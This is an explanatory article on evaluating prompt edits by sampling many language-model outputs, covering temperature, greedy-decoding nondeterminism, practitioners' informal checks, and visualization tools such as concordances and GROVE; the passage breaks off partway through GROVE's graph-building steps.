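# Judging a prompt change by its effect on the whole distribution of a language model's outputs

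## A prompt defines a distribution of outputs

A large language model generates text that continues a prompt, which may include an instruction, a document to work on, or a few examples. People who build products or run studies with these models spend much of their time editing prompts. They add a sentence, read the output, and then keep the sentence or delete it. But the same prompt can produce a different output the next time. A prompt defines a probability distribution over possible texts, and each output is one sample from that distribution.

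An *output* here is one complete text that a model returns for a prompt. The *output distribution* gives the probability of each output the model could return for one prompt under fixed settings. Editing the prompt changes this distribution, and comparing one output from before the edit with one from after it shows very little of the change.

### How a model writes an output

In an invented example, a shop uses a model to draft replies to customer complaints. The prompt is a short instruction followed by one complaint about a parcel that came two weeks late. The complaint stays the same for now because changing it would create a different prompt with its own output distribution.

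The model writes its reply in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the loop that produces them. The model takes in the prompt and whatever it has written so far, computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Each choice becomes part of the input to all the later ones, so an early difference of one word can change the rest of the reply.

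The probability of a whole output follows by multiplication. If $x$ is the prompt and the output $y$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If each token in a 100-token reply has a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Even an ordinary reply is therefore improbable as an exact text. There are also far too many possible outputs to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible sequences of only 20 tokens. An output distribution therefore has to be estimated from a *sample*, a set of outputs drawn independently from it.

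Exact texts are seldom what matters anyway. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give the example of two sentences that recommend the same radiation therapy in different word order: the model may assign them different probabilities, and a doctor would not care. The useful quantities are sums over many texts. The share of acceptable replies is

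$$P(\text{acceptable} \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ acceptable}} p(y \mid x),$$

where a *judge* (a person, a rule or another model) decides which outputs count as acceptable. A *failure rate* is the same kind of sum, taken over the outputs that show a specified failure.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

Suppose the model is about to write the first token of the reply, and only three tokens have any realistic chance: "Sorry" with a score of 2, "Thank" with 1, and "Unfortunately" with 0. The standard conversion from scores $z_i$ to probabilities, the softmax function, is

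$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The *temperature* $T$ controls how random the choice of each next token is. At $T = 1$ the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Changing the temperature changes how far apart the probabilities are but not the scores.

| Setting | "Sorry" | "Thank" | "Unfortunately" |
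|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Temperature 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Temperature 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The opening "Unfortunately" is nearly twelve times as common at temperature 2 as at 0.5, so if replies that start this way tend to go wrong, raising the temperature can raise the failure rate. A failure rate therefore depends on both the prompt and its settings. Top-k and top-p sampling also affect it, because they set the probabilities of the least probable tokens to zero before the decoder draws. This trims the *tail*, the improbable part of the distribution where rare failures lie.

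*Greedy decoding*, the last row, always takes the most probable next token. Temperature 0 usually means the same thing, because the formula would divide by zero there and software decodes greedily instead. Greedy decoding is popular because one prompt then leads to one output, which seems to avoid the whole difficulty.

### What temperature 0 leaves unsolved

The greedy output is only one path through the distribution, and not always a typical one. At the next token in the example, the model might give 35% to "for", 33% to "about" and 32% to "to" after "Sorry", but 99% to "you" after "Thank". Greedy decoding writes "Sorry for", which has a probability of 0.665 × 0.35, or 23.3%, while "Thank you" has 24.2%. It therefore misses the most probable two-token opening, and it doesn't show that a third of replies would have begun without an apology. A safety test that relies on greedy decoding can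 miss failures in the same way.

Greedy decoding is also a poor way to detect change, because it can hide a large shift or exaggerate a small one. An edit that raises "Unfortunately" from 9% to 30% doesn't change the greedy opening if "Sorry" is still the most likely. In another prompt, where "Sorry" leads "Thank" by 45% to 44%, a shift of two percentage points toward "Thank" changes the greedy opening from always "Sorry" to always "Thank".

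In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) measured how easily the greedy output changes. She ran prompts 20 or 30 times each at temperature 0 and divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs. For gpt-4o-mini, the ratio was 0.24 when she repeated the prompt exactly and 0.57 when she swapped in synonyms or made other small changes that kept the meaning. The study is small, the models are old, and the ratio counts a harmless paraphrase as a new text, but the wording of the prompt clearly affected the greedy output.

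The first of those two figures is odd, since a perfectly repeatable model would score between 0.03 and 0.05. The reason is that computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer may evaluate $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0 but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most run-to-run variation to the way servers group requests from different users into batches. The load on the server determines the batch size, which changes the order in which the hardware adds and shifts the scores for one user's prompt in their last digits. This usually doesn't affect the output, but it can swap the ranking of two tokens that nearly tie. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one such swap. On one run, "know" had a probability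 of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while on another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further splits followed. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) shows how rare changes in the top token can add up. In one test of a small model, running a text in a batch of 32 instead of alone changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were near-ties. Yet on a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of outputs differed somewhere between the two conditions. The two percentages come from separate measurements but are compatible. At 0.19% a step, a 400-token output would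 have about a 53% chance of at least one change if the steps were independent.

Even under greedy decoding, a model's accuracy can vary with hardware and batch size. Yuan and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across 12 combinations of the two, for one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics contest. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found that changing only the attention backend, the routine that computes one part of the model's calculation, changed the text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. It is hard to predict how much variation a given user will see. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the effect happened to vanish at certain text lengths, so someone testing at 512 tokens would have concluded that the problem did not exist.

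Engineers can remove this variation. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical outputs by using routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, though in a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 even with an improved version. At higher temperatures, a fixed random seed makes sampling repeat the same draws when everything else matches. Repeatability is valuable for debugging, but repeating one draw a thousand times reveals nothing about the rest of the distribution. The variation that remains at temperature 0 isn't a sample of the distribution either, because it arises only where tokens nearly tie. It would practically never produce the "Unfortunately" that had a 9% chance.

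Some recent models don't let users change the temperature, so users get a random draw whether they want one or not. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a library that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any non-default temperature. Anthropic's *Migration guide* applies Claude Opus 5's restrictions on sampling settings to Fable 5 as well. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that only the default temperature of 1 works. The default settings can also be unclear. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) reports 200 calls to each of several commercial models, made in September 2026 without setting a temperature, and lists the providers' decoding defaults as unknown.

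### One output from each prompt

Suppose the person who wrote the complaint prompt adds "Be brief," and the share of acceptable replies rises from 70% to 80%. Without knowing these figures, the writer reads one reply from the old prompt and one from the new, as most people do. The two draws are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

| Old prompt's reply | New prompt's reply | Probability | The new prompt looks |
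|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Acceptable | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | The same |
| Unacceptable | Unacceptable | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | The same |
| Unacceptable | Acceptable | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Better |
| Acceptable | Unacceptable | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | Worse |

In 62% of such comparisons, the author sees no difference in acceptability. The better prompt looks better in 24% and worse in 14%, so when the author does see a difference, it favors the worse prompt more than a third of the time (14 cases out of 38).

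If an author instead runs the old prompt twice, one reply will be acceptable and the other not in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of cases. A visible difference is thus slightly more common when the prompt has not changed than after a real improvement of ten points. Rauba and colleagues argue more generally that two single outputs may differ by chance alone, so their difference cannot count as an effect of the edit. Greedy decoding would not solve this problem. It would give the judge one reply per prompt to accept or reject, and repeating the comparison would mostly produce the same two replies.

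That comparison mixes two kinds of variation, within a prompt and between prompts. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed researchers who work with language models and found that they cared about both: how varied the outputs to one prompt are, and whether the differences between prompts are meaningful or just noise. If an acceptable reply scores 1 and any other reply scores 0, single replies in the example have a standard deviation of 0.46 under the old prompt and 0.40 under the new one, at least four times the 0.10 difference between the two averages. Either kind of variation can also change without the other. The instruction "Be brief." might leave the share of acceptable replies unchanged but make all the replies sound alike, which would be a nuisance in a tool for writing stories but not in a bank's statement of its fees.

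The shop would first want to know what share of replies are acceptable. It would also have three harder questions, none of which it could answer from a single output.

1. *Did a rare failure become more or less common?* Say that a few replies promise a refund the shop does not owe. If one reply in a hundred does so, 99 single-reply checks in a hundred will pass, and if the edit doubles the rate, 98 still will.
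2. *Do the replies now share a template?* A *template* is a wording, structure, name or plot that recurs across outputs that could have differed. Recurrence is a relation between outputs. A reply that apologises, blames the courier and offers a voucher looks perfectly good until the next forty do the same.
3. *Would another wording have done the same?* Perhaps replacing "Write a reply" with "Draft a reply", with no mention of length, would have moved the distribution just as far. *Prompt sensitivity* is how far the output distribution moves when the prompt changes, above all when its meaning stays the same. To credit the request for brevity, the author has to know what such neutral edits do, and that takes outputs from prompts that the author never meant to use.

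### What a single output can establish

A single output can prove that a behaviour is possible. If in even one reply to the new prompt the model promises a refund the customer isn't owed, the failure rate under those settings is above zero.

The softmax function gives every token some probability, so almost any text is possible unless top-k or top-p sampling cuts off the tail. Observing a failure is stronger evidence about its rate than knowing that it is possible. If the failure came on the first draw, a rate of one in a million is very hard to believe. But that observation is only twice as likely under a rate of 80% as under one of 40%, so it does little to distinguish between those rates. An observed failure is also much weaker evidence when someone has picked it from thousands of attempts without saying so, as with a striking screenshot shared online.

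Often someone only needs to know that a prompt can produce a certain output. A company that must never reveal one customer's address to another can withdraw a prompt after the first leak, and a developer who wants to reproduce a bug needs one case of it. A single output is also enough when a person will check it and use only that one. A mathematician with a correct proof doesn't need to know how many other attempts would have failed, and an employee who reads a drafted reply before sending it can judge the reply on its merits.

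A single reply, good or bad, does not show how reliable a prompt is. Reif and colleagues cite earlier research in which some people stopped editing a prompt once it had produced the behaviour they wanted a single time, and others abandoned a promising prompt after one failure. The shop's improved prompt still fails one time in five, so about one in five people who tested it once would see a failure and could abandon it too.

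## How practitioners inspect outputs now, and what they miss

Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who had used language models on open-ended tasks, where no single answer is right, such as writing stories, holding an empathetic conversation or making up film reviews for a dataset. The researchers knew that a single output can mislead, so they usually ran the prompt a few more times and read the outputs.

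### Five to ten outputs and an impression

Eight of the 13 researchers said they often start with an automatic metric, such as accuracy on an existing benchmark or a diversity score, but they tended to find these metrics a poor fit. One said no metric really applied to the problem. Another could score a conversation's coherence but not its empathy. A third had looked closely at a benchmark similar to the task and decided it didn't cover what mattered.

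Practitioners read the outputs, usually in a raw text file or an IPython notebook, which shows the results of each block of code beneath it. They routinely drew five to ten outputs to "get a feel" for the prompt, but opinions differed on how many it takes to judge one, from a handful to hundreds. One researcher wanted to see the model's rare behaviour, so before she could call it from a program, she got her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand in the ChatGPT window. Another found several outputs expensive to produce and hard to take in, and set the temperature to zero despite knowing that the variation was still there. A third tried to avoid looking at the outputs at all.

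The researchers described what they were looking for in statistical terms. They wanted to know what an average output was like, how far the outputs spread, where they diverged and which were outliers. For safety and reliability, they cared most about outliers, even though these are rare. They had no shared way to measure any of this for text, and one called the whole procedure an "impression test". Another had asked for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. She wondered whether to call those stories similar. The answer depends on whether someone needs the plots or the names to vary.

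In the example of the invented shop's complaint prompt, adding "Be brief." raised the share of acceptable replies from 70% to 80%. If the prompt's author reads ten replies from each version and counts the acceptable ones, the new prompt comes out ahead in 60% of such comparisons, level in 18% and behind in 22%. With one reply from each, the figures were 24%, 62% and 14%. Ten replies are far more informative than one, but the worse prompt also comes out ahead more often, because ties are rarer. Ten replies are also too few to reveal many of the rare outputs. If one reply in a hundred promises a refund that the shop doesn't owe, 90% of samples of ten will contain no such promise.

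### How far thirteen interviews can be trusted

Reif and colleagues found their participants by snowball sampling, in which people already in a study suggest others, so the participants probably have acquaintances and working habits in common. Ten were PhD students, two were research scientists in industry and one was a faculty member. Sessions lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewers were designing a tool for displaying many outputs, and they demonstrated an early version in each session. One of their standard questions, "When are multiple outputs important?", presupposed that they sometimes are. They also recruited only people with experience of open-ended tasks, who were likely to have some dissatisfaction with standard metrics.

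The interviews are good evidence that these habits and frustrations exist, but the 61% is a poor estimate of how common they are. Even if the 13 had been a random sample of all such researchers, eight out of 13 would be compatible with a true share from about 36% to 82%. The individual stories are more convincing because the interviewers asked for a specific, recent example where possible, and a leading question is unlikely to have produced the account of the husband typing prompts into ChatGPT.

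People in other jobs describe much the same thing. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, in fields such as health care, law, education and car manufacturing. Twelve said they begin with "vibe checks", informal tests judged by feel. Only three could explain at all clearly what they do during one. Thirteen had also tried automated tests, but none ran a large standard benchmark suite on a product, and one described such benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for the purpose. The practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) likewise made a small change to a prompt and read a handful of outputs to get a feel for its effect. They found the alternative, formal benchmarking, costly.

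Surveys provide some larger numbers, though these are still self-reports. Van der Maden and colleagues cite research at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey answers, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' effort and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. The preference for manual inspection predates the boom of 2022. They also cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of people who worked on text generation before then, in which 71% trusted manual inspection over automated measures.

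The product interviews took place between February and May 2025, a long time ago in this field. Only three of the 19 were then using a language model to judge outputs, and that share has probably grown.

### Why patterns are hard to see in a notebook

Suppose the person writing the shop's prompt prints 20 replies of about 100 words each in a notebook, and 12 of them follow one template: an apology, a line blaming the courier and the offer of a voucher. The replies appear in one long column, and the screen shows perhaps three or four at a time.

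The prompt's author reads these replies one at a time, and each can look fine on its own. To notice that the ninth resembles the second, the author has to remember the second, which has scrolled off the screen. Twenty replies form 190 pairs, and nobody compares them all. In an experiment by Reif and colleagues, some crowdworkers who were given plain lists of outputs complained that they had to "remember what you read 20 lines ago".

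The parts that replies share also appear in different places and in different words. One reply opens with "I'm so sorry your parcel was late" and ends with £5 off the next order. Another thanks the customer for writing, mentions the delivery company in its third sentence and offers a voucher before apologising. The likeness would be obvious in a table with apologies in one column and offers in another, but in running text the author has to find the matching parts first. Searching for "voucher" would miss the £5 reply, which doesn't contain the word.

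After reading 20 replies, the author has a sense that vouchers come up a lot, but hasn't counted. "A lot" could mean eight replies or fourteen, so if the next version of the prompt produces ten, the author can't tell whether the number rose or fell. Unusual replies can also distort the author's impression. If one of the 20 addresses the customer as "Your Majesty", the author may describe that one to colleagues afterwards.

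When the practitioner adds "Be brief." to the prompt and reruns the notebook cell, the new replies replace the old ones by default. The practitioner then has to compare the 20 new replies with the previous 20 from memory. Copying the cell before editing it keeps both sets, but several screens apart. Saving each set to its own text file also keeps both, but the file doesn't record which prompt, model and temperature produced the replies unless the practitioner writes that down. After five or six edits, it can be hard to tell which version of the prompt produced the good replies.

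These problems come from the default way of working, since a notebook can run any analysis its user writes. A table with one row for each output and columns for the prompt and settings would prevent the last of them, and some people do keep one. A designer of a creative-writing assistant told van der Maden and colleagues about a "gigantic spreadsheet" in which she ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked herself whether each line sounded like a real person speaking, and gave each a mark out of ten. She then compared the marks to see which prompt was doing best. She still called the result "vibes", but unlike an impression, the marks can be averaged, and they are still there after the next edit.

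*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) lists several ready-made tools that go somewhat further, including ChainForge, an open-source visual toolkit for testing hypotheses about prompts, and promptfoo, which shows the outputs of several prompts in a grid. According to the paper, most of these tools borrow their method from software testing and often assume that someone has already supplied the right answers, which open-ended tasks lack. A grid brings scattered versions together, but it can also give a false sense of coverage. If each cell holds one output, the user is still comparing single draws, only more of them at once.

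### Whether reading leads to better prompts

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) documented the habit of judging a prompt by one output in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*. They found participants, who were not AI experts, stopping after one success or giving up after one failure. Reif and colleagues quote their diagnosis that users "over-generalized from single data points", and He and colleagues add, from the same study, that people designed prompts more opportunistically than systematically and often did worse as a result. Models were much weaker then, but better models don't remove the mistake, because it lies in how people reason from a single sample.

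An obvious response is to give people more outputs to read, and He and colleagues tested something close to this. They asked 20 participants, nearly all graduate students, to write a prompt that made GPT-4o label tweets about COVID on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The labels were meant to match the participant's own judgment, so there was no answer key. Working in a spreadsheet, participants read the model's labels, revised the prompt and ran it again, at least four times. Half received 50 tweets a round and half received 10. At the end, each participant labelled another 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers checked every version of that person's prompt against those labels.

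People who revised a prompt at least four times got, on the whole, no closer to what they wanted. After four revisions, accuracy had risen for 9 participants, fallen for 10 and stayed the same for 1. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 55.3%, or about half a tweet in 50. A second measure, which penalises a label more the further it is from the participant's own, got slightly worse.

The study's more specific findings are less certain. By the end, 6 of the 10 people who saw 50 tweets a round had improved, against 3 of the 10 who saw 10. This fits the idea that more reading helps, but a split at least this uneven would happen 37% of the time if the nine people who improved had been divided between the groups at random. By chance, the 10-tweet group also started with better prompts, and its accuracy was still slightly higher at the end (55.6% against 53.6%).

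Some participants could also read the model's explanations of its labels. Only 2 of those 8 improved, compared with 7 of the 12 who saw no explanations. The people who read explanations agreed more with one another when they labelled tweets by hand, with an average kappa of 0.33 against 0.19, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. He and colleagues suspect that the explanations led people to label tweets more as the model did, although the exercise was meant to bring the model's labels closer to theirs. If so, reading outputs can change a reader's standard for judging them, and an author who has read forty polite replies with vouchers may start to think that a good reply sounds like that.

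The experiment differs from the shop's situation in an important way because its participants saw only one output for each of many tweets, so the study did not directly test how well people judge variation within one prompt. This difference may also explain part of the participants' difficulty. The tool drew new tweets for each round, keeping only those the participant had marked. When the labels looked better after a revision, participants could not tell whether the cause was the new wording, easier tweets or a lucky draw.

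### Ten outputs instead of one

Reading several outputs of the same prompt might show people how much a model's answers vary. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested whether it also makes people trust a model less blindly and treat it less like a person. They recruited 19 people at their university, again mostly graduate students, and assigned each of them one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, how to keep a healthy work-life balance, or a riddle about siblings. Each participant saw GPT-4's answers, generated at temperature 1, as a single output, as ten outputs in plain text, and as ten outputs with similar passages highlighted in the same color. After each format, participants filled in questionnaires about their workload, their trust in the system and how human it seemed.

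Across all the questionnaires, Swoopes and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three forms. Reif and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that a single output fosters undue trust and anthropomorphism, but that was the hypothesis, not the result. With 19 participants spread over four questions, a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

The follow-up interviews suggest why there might be no simple effect. Many participants seemed to trust the model more when its outputs agreed. One participant with the riddle was inclined to trust a single answer "because I don't know any better", but took a batch of conflicting answers as evidence that the model didn't know the answer. Participants who saw ten matching answers about Jupiter trusted the model more, and one said they would no longer bother to check Google. But someone with the lightbulb question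 took the variety of facts as a sign of knowledge, and someone who had asked for advice thought the variation made the model more human, since a person asked the same thing ten times would also vary.

Agreement among outputs suggests what a model tends to answer, but showing that the answer is correct takes separate evidence. In the riddle, Keira and Clarissa have brothers and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. The question is who has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. Of the ten outputs that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight begin by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the oldest. A reader who trusted the majority would be confident in a wrong answer.

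Participants had up to four minutes to read the ten plain outputs, or 24 seconds per output. They didn't report a significantly higher workload than with one output, and the researchers suspect that some may not have engaged with all the text. People who scroll through outputs in a notebook at work don't have to read closely either.

### The case for reading

Many of the researchers Reif and colleagues interviewed considered reading outputs directly the more productive method, at least early on, when a benchmark would have been premature. They had good reason, because building a benchmark means deciding in advance what to test. Until someone reads the shop's replies, nobody knows that the model sometimes promises refunds, so nobody writes a test for it. A person reading ten replies can notice an unexpected promise, a wrong name or a strangely cheerful tone without having listed them beforehand,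 and the reading takes a few minutes and no code.

Reading outputs also gives a prompt's author something to act on. Van der Maden and colleagues repeatedly heard that teams had collected evaluation data but couldn't use it to make improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the component that looks up documents or the model itself. If the share of acceptable replies falls from 80% to 70%, the shop can't tell from that figure which sentence of its prompt to change, but it might find out by reading the unacceptable replies. One of the practitioners, who worked on legal research, found thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of little use because they don't distinguish between the several very specific ways a legal answer can go wrong. A developer of a system that writes up clinical conversations pointed out that one wrong word can negate an entire report. Such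 an error would barely change an average score.

Standard tests can also miss what a particular user cares about. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) examines how people "vibe-test" models by writing prompts that suit their own needs and judging the outputs by their own criteria. It also presents an automated version that rewrites benchmark prompts to match a short description of a user. In several comparisons between two models, personalising the prompts changed which model was preferred. Rewriting the prompts without personalising them mostly did not change the ranking. This suggests that informal testers are detecting a real difference, though it supports their choice of prompts more than their reading only a few outputs for each.

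Van der Maden and colleagues go further and argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models, which researchers should support instead of trying to replace. Their interviews show that practitioners value the checks, which one participant called "irreplaceable", but nobody in the study measured whether the checks improved products. The experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to measuring this, though on a different task, and found that reading and revising helped about as often as it hurt.

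Some work requires little reading of outputs. Two of the researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed were content with automatic metrics. One was improving a model's general accuracy, for which standard benchmarks exist. The other, who worked on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), checked a metric on a few cases, found that it "seemed OK" and didn't look much further. Both wanted to improve models in general, so they had less need to know how one prompt behaves in one setting.

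Given the strengths of reading, practitioners could use it to find out what to look for, then draw a larger sample to see how often it happens. One of van der Maden and colleagues' participants, a data scientist who worked on tools for law enforcement, already did roughly this. He started with a few manual prompts to work out what to look for. Then he systematically produced many more outputs, varying the prompts, the models and settings such as temperature, and collected them in a spreadsheet for the tool's users to rate.

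## Showing many outputs at once

Someone who notices something odd in ten replies from the shop's complaint prompt can generate 100 more in a few minutes, but making sense of them is harder. A layout that keeps every word leaves the reader to find what recurs, while one that summarises the outputs loses some of what they contain.

Comparing outputs two at a time keeps the most detail. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) describes a browser tool that sets two outputs side by side, marks the words that differ and colours each token by the probability the model gave it. Clicking a token shows its alternatives. When two models answered a question about the novelist Italo Calvino, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave its 26th token a probability of 11.76% and GPT-4o gave its 26th a probability of 49.27%, so Gemini was much more likely to have written something else at that point.

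Token probabilities show more about the distribution than the text alone, but only along the path the model took. For a reply that opens with "Sorry", a tool that displays them could show that "Thank" had a 24.5% chance, but not how a reply beginning with "Thank" would have continued. Reading outputs in pairs also takes too long for large samples.

### Lining up the text

A plain list of 100 outputs shows every output in full, but the reader has to remember which passages correspond. Software can help by lining up those passages.

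For *Visualizing textual distributions of repeated LLM responses to characterize LLM knowledge* (2023), Brath, Bradley and Jonker asked two models 60 times each to continue a well-known passage from *Alice in Wonderland*. They gave each output one row, lined the rows up where the text began to match the book, coloured the matching words green and sorted the rows by how many words matched. The sorted rows formed steps because many outputs matched for about 30 or 60 words and then departed from the book, often at the end of a sentence. In 27 of the 60 outputs from one model, made by Cohere, the text matched for about 60 words, skipped the same stretch of the book and then matched again. A reader could easily miss this pattern in an unsorted list.

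This display needs a correct text to line the outputs up against, and the shop has no correct reply. For open questions, Brath and colleagues sampled 1,000 outputs and built a mind map, a branching diagram of the names and word groups that recurred. More frequent ones got larger nodes, and the smallest nodes stood for two repetitions, so a failure that occurred only once could not appear.

A concordance needs no correct text. It is an old tool of literary scholars, a table that collects every occurrence of a word and prints the occurrences in a column with their surroundings on either side. For the shop, part of a concordance for "refund" might look like this:

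| Before | Word | After |
|---|---|---|
| I'm afraid we can't | refund | orders that arrive late. |
| I'm afraid we can't | refund | the delivery charge. |
| Please keep the parcel, and we'll | refund | you in full. |
| I've spoken to the team, and we'll | refund | you in full. |
| Please tell us if you would like a | refund | or a voucher. |

The two promises the shop doesn't want to make are now next to each other, although they may have come from replies 12 and 87. But the table, like any word search, misses a reply that offers "your money back" without using the search word.

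In 2022, Gero, Kummerfeld and Glassman applied this method to language models in *Sensemaking Interfaces for Human Evaluation of Language Model Outputs*. Their program makes a table for each of the most common nouns and names, and for grammatical patterns such as an adjective followed by a noun, so the user doesn't have to guess the right word. It sorts the rows to bring repeated text together and prints the repetitions in grey. They tried it on 1,000 three-sentence stories about a toddler and a toy rabbit. Within minutes, they found a group of stories in the "rabbit" table in which the rabbit's head came off, and saw in the "toddler" table that many stories ended in tears.

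Gero and colleagues then changed one word of the prompt and compared 100 outputs from each version. When they asked for a "crazy" story, the rabbit often came to life. Asking for a "funny" story had much the same effect and produced hardly any humour. They noticed no difference with "exciting" or "boring".

The demonstration shows that a concordance can reveal unexpected content, but not that it works better than a list, because nobody looked for the same problems in a list. The researchers also did the looking themselves, knowing which prompt each story came from, and they didn't count. If "boring" had raised the share of sad endings from 20% to 30%, they could well have missed it.

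### Highlighting inside the full text

A display can also leave every output whole and colour the parts that recur. In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) designed such a display for tens to hundreds of outputs, a range they call the mesoscale. They had interviewed eight people who worked with language models, and all eight read outputs by hand. One start-up founder had printed out a thousand outputs and read them all. Another put a few people in a conference room with a large pile of outputs.

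Their display arranges outputs in a grid whose rows and columns the user chooses. For example, each column might hold one version of the prompt and each row one draw. The user can turn on different kinds of highlighting. "Exact matches" colours strings of three or more words that several outputs share. "Unique words" marks the five most distinctive words in each output, meaning words that are frequent there and rare in the other outputs.

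The most elaborate kind, positional diction clustering, groups sentences that use similar words at similar points in different outputs. For two sentences $X$ and $Y$, the similarity in wording is

$$s = \frac{|X \text{ in } Y| + |Y \text{ in } X|}{|X| + |Y|},$$

where $|X \text{ in } Y|$ is the number of words of $X$ that also occur in $Y$, and $|X|$ is the length of $X$ in words. "We are sorry your parcel was late" has seven words, "Sorry that your parcel came late" has six, and they share four, so $s$ is 8/13, or 0.62. The program multiplies $s$ by 1.5 and adds a score for similarity of position. If the total exceeds 1.2, it can put the two sentences in one group, provided that at least 70% of the sentences in the group come from different outputs. Each group gets its own colour. If forty of the shop's replies apologise near the start and offer a voucher near the end, the same two colours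 appear in the same places forty times.

Those settings make it easy for sentences to be grouped. If the position score runs from 0 to 1, two opening sentences of seven words each can end up in the same group because they share one word, such as "for" (1.5 × 2/14 + 1 = 1.21). Gero and colleagues found that groups sometimes grew so large that it was unclear why two sentences belonged together.

A study with 24 graduate students compared the display with a plain list that grouped the outputs by model or prompt and let the user collapse each group. In one task, the students chose and edited one of nine rewritten emails. The display made no significant difference to how long they took or how satisfied they were with the email, probably because nine short emails are easy to read in either format. In the other task, they had up to ten minutes to list differences between 25 outputs from GPT-3.5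 and 25 from GPT-4, and they listed significantly more with the highlighted grid than with the plain list.

This result favours highlighting, with two reservations. The students spent longer with the grid, 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8, and those who spent longer tended to list more differences. Gero and colleagues suggest that the grid may have helped by keeping people engaged. The researchers also counted the differences without checking that they were present in the outputs, so a display that led people to see false patterns would have scored well too.

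Eight case studies, in which people brought their own work, show better where highlighting helps. One participant was writing a prompt to give feedback on journalism and was hesitant to look at many outputs. When she looked at 50, she found one failure, which a sample of ten would probably have missed. She planned to build the prompt into a web application, where one bad output would break the steps that followed.

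Highlighting worked badly when outputs varied too much or too little. A participant generating poems and stories saw no highlighted sentences because no two outputs were similar enough, while in other cases so much was highlighted that the groups were hard to tell apart. Exact matches tended to be stock phrases such as "However, it is important to note", which reveal little about content. Another layout separated the sentences from their outputs and listed them by group. This made one-off sentences easy to find, but a participant studying trademark disputes said she couldn't tell what a sentence meant without the text around it.

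### Merging outputs into a graph

The team that interviewed the 13 researchers about their habits went further and built GROVE, an interactive tool that merges the outputs themselves. It draws a graph, a diagram of nodes joined by links, in which each node is a word or phrase and each output is a path from left to right. The construction is easiest to follow on three short sentences, invented here as outputs to a question about the shop's policy:

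- Damaged parcels qualify for refunds.
- Late parcels qualify for vouchers.
- Delayed orders qualify for vouchers.

GROVE builds the graph in five steps.

1. It splits each output into tokens. These are not the model's own tokens, which the designers couldn't obtain. By default GROVE splits at spaces, which gives 15 words here, though the user can choose to split at commas or at the ends of sentences.
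2. It turns each output into a chain, with a node for each word and an arrow to the next word.
3. It merges similar words from different chains. To compare two words, it uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Suppose "late" and "delayed" have a similarity of 0.8, "parcels" and "orders" 0.6, and "refunds" and "vouchers" 0.4, while "damaged" scores no more than 0.3 with either of the other openings. Identical words score 1. The default threshold is 0.5, so "late" merges with "delayed" and "parcels" with "orders", but "refunds" and "vouchers" stay apart. Seven nodes remain.
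4. It collapses stretches without branches. Every path runs through "parcels/orders", "qualify" and "for" in that order, so these three become one node. Five nodes remain.
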